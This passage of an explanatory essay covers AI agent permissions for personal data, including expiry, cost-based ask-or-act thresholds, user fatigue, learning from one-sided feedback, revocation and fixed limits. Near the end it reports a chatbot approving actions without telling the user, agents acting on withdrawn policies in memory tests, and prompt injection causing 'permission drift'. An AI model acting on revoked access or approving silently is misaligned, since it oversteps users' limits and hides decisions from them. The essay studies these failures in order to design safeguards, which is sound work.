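The right time limit depends almost entirely on the half-life, which nobody seems to have measured for an agent's access to personal data. The half-lives in the table are invented, and the true value is probably different for a calendar than for a folder of payslips.

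The calculation also treats the agent as certain at the start, but one approval doesn't justify certainty. In the earlier example, an agent that was 80% sure before Ana's yes was only 82% sure after it. With a six-month half-life, its confidence would fall to 58% after three months, assuming that access she didn't want at first doesn't become welcome later.

If she uses the agent during those months and doesn't complain, its confidence should recover a little. In the earlier estimate for software professionals, silence raised the odds by a factor of about 1.15, so one claim that passes without complaint would lift 0.71 to 0.74. But only an answer from her should restart the clock. If every use restarted it, as though each were a new approval, Ana's permission would never expire, however little attention she was paying.

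The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part. People's wishes about their data probably change around events such as a new job, a divorce or an illness, and stay fairly stable in between. If so, an agent that asks again on a fixed schedule will ask too often in quiet years and too late after an event. This favors letting permissions lapse mainly when the context changes, with a long time limit for changes the agent fails to notice. A time limit also helps when a withdrawal doesn't get through. In one of Santos-Grueiro's designs, an approval service gives another service a single-use permission that can remain valid after the user withdraws the approval behind it. The permission's short expiry limits how long it can outlast that approval.

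For Ana's receipts, the software could combine these rules by opening the folder only during a claim, suspending the permission if her employer changes or a new kind of file appears, and asking her once a year whether to keep it. If she withdraws the permission, the change should take effect at once. Claude Code already does this with its own rules, which stop applying from the agent's next action once removed. With the combined rules, Ana would answer one or two questions a year about the folder, compared with 12 if she had to approve access for every claim.

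### Whether refusals should lapse too

Ana's refusal to share her medical folder can also become outdated. She may have refused because she wasn't claiming medical bills that month, and a year later she might be glad of the help. If the agent never asks again, it will keep avoiding a folder she would now let it open, and she may not remember that her refusal is why her claims are incomplete.

When an approval lapses, the agent loses access and has to ask. If a refusal lapsed too, the agent still shouldn't gain access, but it could ask Ana again, and people don't refuse reliably. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants shared data 37.6% of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. If Ana approved unwanted requests at that rate and each answer were independent, the chance of at least one yes after three requests would be 1 − 0.624³, or 76%. A refusal that expired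 every few months would sooner or later be replaced by an approval, and if Ana answered "always", that approval could stay in the record indefinitely.

The answers are probably not independent, since someone who cares about her medical papers will keep refusing. The calculation still shows why receipts and medical papers shouldn't have the same time limit. An unnecessary question about receipts takes Ana a few seconds, while one about medical papers also gives her another chance to make a mistake she can't undo.

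Existing products give prohibitions priority over permissions. In Claude Code, a deny rule overrides any matching allow rule, even a more specific one, and Codex applies the strictest matching rule. Neither agent reopens these prohibitions on a schedule. But people usually set such rules on purpose, whereas Ana may have clicked "no" to one prompt.

The wording of her answer should therefore decide how long the refusal lasts. After "no, but ask me next time", the agent can ask again at the next claim. "Never" should stand until Ana changes it. After a plain no, the agent could wait until she does something related to the refusal, such as asking it to claim a dentist's bill. It could then tell her that she refused access to the medical folder in April and ask whether she wants to attach the bill or open the folder for this claim. The agent shouldn't ask again just because it concludes that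 the medical papers would be useful, since they would have been just as useful on the day she refused.

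## When to act on the estimate and when to ask

Suppose a taxi receipt is missing from Ana's folder when her agent files a claim. The taxi company has probably emailed it, but no permission she has given covers her inbox. The agent can open the inbox, ask her first, or file the claim without the taxi. The best choice depends on how likely she is to refuse and on what each kind of mistake would cost her. Four quantities describe this:

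- p, the chance that Ana would refuse the access;
- L, the harm if the agent opens data she would have refused;
- c, the cost of interrupting her with a prompt;
- b, the benefit of an access she would have allowed.

Opening the inbox costs pL on average, because the harm arises only if she would have refused. Going without costs (1 − p)b, because she loses the benefit only if she would have agreed. A question costs c whatever she answers, provided that she answers accurately. Asking is therefore the cheapest choice when

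c < pL and c < (1 − p)b

which means when p lies between c/L and 1 − c/b. Below that range the agent should open the data, and above it the agent should leave the data alone.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, a study of when a coding agent should stop for approval, Turan (2026) set the penalty at 50 for letting through the worst actions and 1 for a needless prompt. With those values, Ana's agent should ask once p exceeds 1/50, or 2%. If the taxi receipt is worth five prompts to her, asking remains the best choice until p reaches 80%.

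An agent would rarely be sure enough to keep its chance of being wrong under 2%. If it starts out 80% sure of Ana's consent, it needs about 19 habitual approvals to reach that level, and each must be separate evidence. Even the most confident quarter of Wu and colleagues' predictions were wrong 5.6% of the time. A standing permission is different because Ana has already answered the question herself.

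Turan chose the penalties of 50 and 1, and a smaller ratio between them would lead to fewer questions. We can roughly estimate Ana's ratio from her choices. If she wants the agent to ask before reading her inbox even though she refuses only one request in 20, she accepts 20 prompts to prevent one unwanted read, so she must consider an unwanted read at least 20 times as bad as a prompt.

### When the user doesn't read the question

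The formula so far assumes that Ana refuses every request she should refuse. Let r be the share of unwanted requests that she actually catches. Asking then costs c + p(1 − r)L, because some unwanted accesses still go ahead with her approval. It beats opening the data without asking only if

c < prL

The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. At that rate the threshold rises from 2% to 1 / (0.136 × 50), or about 15%. After 50 or more prompts they caught 5%, which raises the threshold to 40%.

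The agent can also go without the receipt, so a p below 15% is not enough to justify opening Ana's inbox. If she catches 13.6% of unwanted requests and the receipt is worth five prompts, asking beats going without only when p is below 8%. Asking beats opening the inbox only when p is above 15%, so asking is never the best choice here. The agent should open the inbox if p is below b / (b + L), or 9%, and otherwise file the claim without the taxi. Asking a user who approves almost everything takes up their attention and prevents little harm.

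The table applies the same calculation to three kinds of data. The values of L and b are invented, and a prompt costs 1.

| Data | L | b | If the user catches every unwanted request | If the user catches 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music history | 5 | 2 | Ask when p is 20% to 50% | Never ask; open below 29% |
| Email inbox | 50 | 5 | Ask when p is 2% to 80% | Never ask; open below 9% |
| Passport scan | 500 | 20 | Ask when p is 0.2% to 95% | Ask when p is 1.5% to 4.2% |

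A single threshold for all data would work badly. At 2%, the agent would keep interrupting Ana about her music. At 20%, it would open her passport scan even when there was nearly a one-in-five chance that she would object. On average, that would be as bad for her as almost 100 prompts. The answers that Wu and colleagues collected suggest that people are also more likely to refuse access to a passport.

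*Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), a field study with 36 participants, had a similar rule for phones. It aimed to reduce habitual approval by leaving out permission requests that were "either expected, reversible, or unconcerning". An expected request has a low p, and a reversible or unconcerning one has a low L. But reading is never fully reversible, so an agent that only reads can't use reversibility as a reason not to ask.

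Each question also makes the next answer less reliable. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each additional review, down to a floor of 20%. On 125 coding actions, many chosen to be hard to judge, the safest policy sent 64% to the reviewer and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 57%. Turan acknowledges that the shape of this result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and no people took part. But the assumption matches how Anthropic's testers behaved. Users can also stop reading prompts altogether. Of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval, including users who had switched off every prompt to escape hundreds of them per session. When deciding whether to ask about Ana's music, the agent should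 therefore also consider that the prompt will make her less attentive when it later asks about her passport.

### One-sided feedback

The three choices also differ in what the agent learns from them. If it asks, it gets an answer, though Ana may give it carelessly. If it does without the data, it never learns that she would have welcomed the access, so a mistaken belief that she would refuse can last indefinitely. If it reads the data without asking, it learns only if she notices and objects.

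Computer scientists call a version of this problem "apple tasting", after *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000). A learner receives apples one at a time, some of them rotten, and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. A later paper, also titled *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023), gives spam filters as an example, since people seldom check the messages a filter rejects.

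Helmbold and colleagues showed how to adapt a learner that relies on full feedback. Suppose that, with full feedback, it would wrongly accept at most M₊ items and wrongly reject at most M₋. The adapted learner also accepts a random share q of the items it would otherwise reject. Over T items, these tests add at most qT mistakes. Each wrong rejection now continues until a test reveals it, which takes 1/q attempts on average, so the wrong rejections grow to about M₋/q. The sum of qT and M₋/q is smallest when q is √(M₋/T), which limits the expected number of mistakes to

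M₊ + 2√(TM₋)

If M₊ and M₋ are both 5 and there are 1,000 items, the learner tests about 7% of the items it would reject. The limit on mistakes is about 146, compared with 10 under full feedback.

How much an agent learns also depends on the kind of boundary. If Ana would refuse exactly one file and allow all the others, an agent that opens everything makes one mistake and then knows the boundary. If she would allow exactly one file, an agent that leaves everything alone learns nothing. Raman and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes in the second case can grow with the square root of the number of requests, although one mistake would be enough with full feedback.

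The theory counts both kinds of mistake equally, but Ana would not. In the first case, the agent's single mistake might be reading her medical file. Her agent also gets less feedback than the apple taster, who always learns that an apple was rotten, because Ana may never notice an unwanted read. The agent should therefore test by asking her instead of by reading. In the example with 1,000 items, that would replace up to about 70 unwanted reads with the same number of prompts.

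The agent doesn't have to choose these questions at random. Nearly all earlier learners of this kind relied on randomness, but *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gives a widely applicable deterministic method. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that also picks which item to consider next, as an agent does when it decides what to ask about. For Ana, the best questions would be about useful data that the agent has withheld only because of its own estimate. The agent should not ask about anything she has refused outright.

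A summary after the task takes less of Ana's attention than a prompt and can reveal both needless blocks and unwanted reads. In it, the agent might report that it opened the receipts folder and two hotel emails, and that it left out a taxi because it had not looked in her inbox. Ana could then allow the inbox next time, and the agent would learn that the block was needless without having read the inbox. A summary comes too late to prevent the harm from an unwanted read, though it may prevent the next one, so it is better suited to data with a low L. Ana may also skip the summary.

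Yan suggests another option for reversible actions, a short countdown during which the user can cancel. When the action is reading data, the countdown would have to run before the access, and silence would count as consent even if Ana's phone was in another room. That might be acceptable for her music history but not for her passport.

### Letting users decide in advance

If people answer prompts badly, they might do better by setting rules beforehand, when nothing is interrupting them. Yan tested this in the August 2026 experiment with the simulated day of 18 actions. The first group approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model reviewed the actions and passed ten of them to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the day's tasks. The third group wrote the "allow", "ask" or "never" rules described earlier.

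| | Approval of every action | Automated review | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between actions and their order, Yan found that its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved every action and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automated review. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. Required actions went ahead at a high rate in all three groups.

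Participants mostly chose "ask", so the rules decided only 46 of the group's 245 overreaching actions in advance, blocking 31 and allowing 15. Participants approved two thirds of the rest when asked, and these approvals accounted for about 90% of the overreaching actions that went through.

The two private reads show the problem most clearly, because no task that day required private data. A "never" rule would have blocked both without affecting any task, but most participants who wrote rules chose "ask". Including automatic approvals, 17 of these 35 participants let the agent read their bank transactions and 19 let it read private messages. In the group that decided on every action, 12 of 34 allowed each read. The participants who wrote rules didn't know what tasks the day would bring, so "ask" may have seemed reasonable.

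The experiment lasted only about 11 minutes. Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment ended, although the gap was slightly larger in the original sample. People with rules may have approved more because they felt writing a rule had already protected them, but the design can't show this. All three groups felt similarly in control, so users might not notice that their rules were protecting them less.

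Yan suggests showing users examples of the requests that an "ask" rule would send back to them. If Ana's rule for her inbox is "ask", she has put off the decision, so a learning agent shouldn't treat the rule as evidence that she would say yes or no.

### Seeing and withdrawing permissions

Whether Ana writes a rule or the agent learns one, she needs to be able to find it and revoke it. In their July 2026 survey of 21 systems for user permissions, Michael and Roesner found that only six clearly let people change or revoke a permission after setting it. Two of the six allow changes only between sessions, so a user could not withdraw access during a long job. Two other systems update their rules from the user's approvals and refusals but offer no way to prevent or undo an update. An agent built like that could learn from Ana's hurried yes, and she could not correct what it had learned.

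The five commercial agents in the survey did better at letting users edit permissions, but they still hid some decisions. Under the "Needs approval" setting, the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept a folder permission in old sessions, and the researchers found no way to revoke it other than using the operating system's controls or uninstalling the app. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for the remote browser it controlled. The companies may have changed these features since the tests.

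A button for revoking permissions isn't enough if the old entry can still reach the model. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested two memory systems that exposed agents to withdrawn policies. In three situations where the agent's instructions had no rule against the action, agents acted on the withdrawn policy in 468 of 540 runs. With such a rule, they did so in 116 of 900 runs. A filter that removed revoked entries before they reached the model reduced both figures to zero. Both systems had a known weakness, so the rates don't describe agents in general, but they are a good reason to handle revocation in software rather than leave it to the model.

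### Learned permissions against explicit rules

Explicit rules are easier to check than a learned estimate. A rule gives the same answer to the same request each time, and Ana can read it and delete it. A learned estimate has none of these properties by default, and it copies her careless approvals along with her considered ones. An attacker might also influence it. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, an article on the study by Wu and colleagues, quotes a warning about "permission drift through prompt injection", in which text planted in an agent's input gradually shifts what the agent treats as allowed.

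But people don't write good rules either, especially when they are tired of prompts. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as permissive. These broad rules are explicit and easy to revoke, but they protect almost nothing. Someone equally tired of questions about her files might allow access to the whole drive.

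Rules that refer to meaning also need an interpreter. In Yan's simulation of "never" rules, sending the language model's uncertain cases to the user cut the share of tools that wrongly got through only from 14% to 11%. It also raised the share of harmless tools that triggered a stop or prompt from 4% to 7%. Most of the dangerous mistakes remained because the model was confident when it made them.

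Learning works better where the boundary is personal and has many exceptions. A predictor can combine the task, the tool and the user's past answers, and Ana doesn't have to foresee which files a claim will need. But a predictor like the one Wu and colleagues tested would still leave most decisions to her if it acted only on confident predictions. She would see somewhat fewer prompts, and her passport would still not be protected well enough.

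A system can remember a user's decisions without predicting them. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes GAAP, which asks the user the first time an agent tries to share a particular item of private data with a particular outside party. GAAP stores "allow" or "deny" for that pair and reuses the answer, so a repeated task needs no new questions. Ana could let GAAP share her passport number with one airline without allowing it for another. However, the stored answer doesn't include the task, so the airline could receive the number for any purpose. GAAP also controls only what the agent shares with others, not what the agent itself may read.

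### Learning inside fixed limits

Ana may not want the ask-or-act formula applied to all her data. If p is 1% and L is 50, opening the data has a lower expected loss than asking. Over 1,000 such accesses, the agent would spare her 1,000 prompts and make about ten unwanted reads, which together count as much as 500 prompts. That is a sensible trade for hotel emails. For medical papers, she may not want the agent to make that trade, however accurate its estimates, and a fixed prohibition excludes those papers from the calculation.

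*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets out an order of checks that fits this idea. Software applies prohibitions first and gives them absolute priority, then approves whatever the user's permissions cover, and sends the rest to a person. Janus, the research system mentioned earlier, puts a permission assistant in the last position, where it can decide some cases and consult the user about others. For Ana's agent, the checks could run as follows:

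1. Software blocks everything she has prohibited, such as the medical folder and passport scans.
2. It opens what a current standing permission covers, such as the receipts folder while a claim is in progress.
3. For other data, the agent may act on its estimate only in areas that she has opened to learning, such as this year's calendar and travel emails, and only if p is below the threshold for that kind of data.
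4. In all remaining cases, it asks her or goes without.

The areas in the third step work like the fixed ceiling described earlier. They apply Zhou and Zhang's principle that information can inform a decision without granting authority. For example, the agent can find the address of Ana's accountant in a trusted directory, but the listing doesn't authorize it to send her payslips there. Likewise, Ana's past approvals can make the agent more confident without giving it access to an area she has never opened. No such limit is needed when the estimate makes the agent more cautious. If the agent suspects that Ana has changed her mind, it can ask about data that a standing permission still covers.

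Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code already combines judgement with fixed limits. A language model decides on most actions, but it never approves some kinds, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. Organisations can add their own prohibitions. Auto mode also ignores allow rules broad enough to permit any command, and it returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. An automated reviewer that recognises danger may still fail to predict that Ana objects to a harmless-looking read.

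Nobody appears to have tested learning inside user-set limits over months with people's own data. The limits would depend on users setting them, and only 16 of the 140 rules in Yan's study were "never". A designer would probably have to block some data by default, such as health records, identity documents and passwords, and let Ana open it deliberately. Some of those defaults would block access she would welcome, so the agent should tell her in its summary which limit kept an expense out of her claim.
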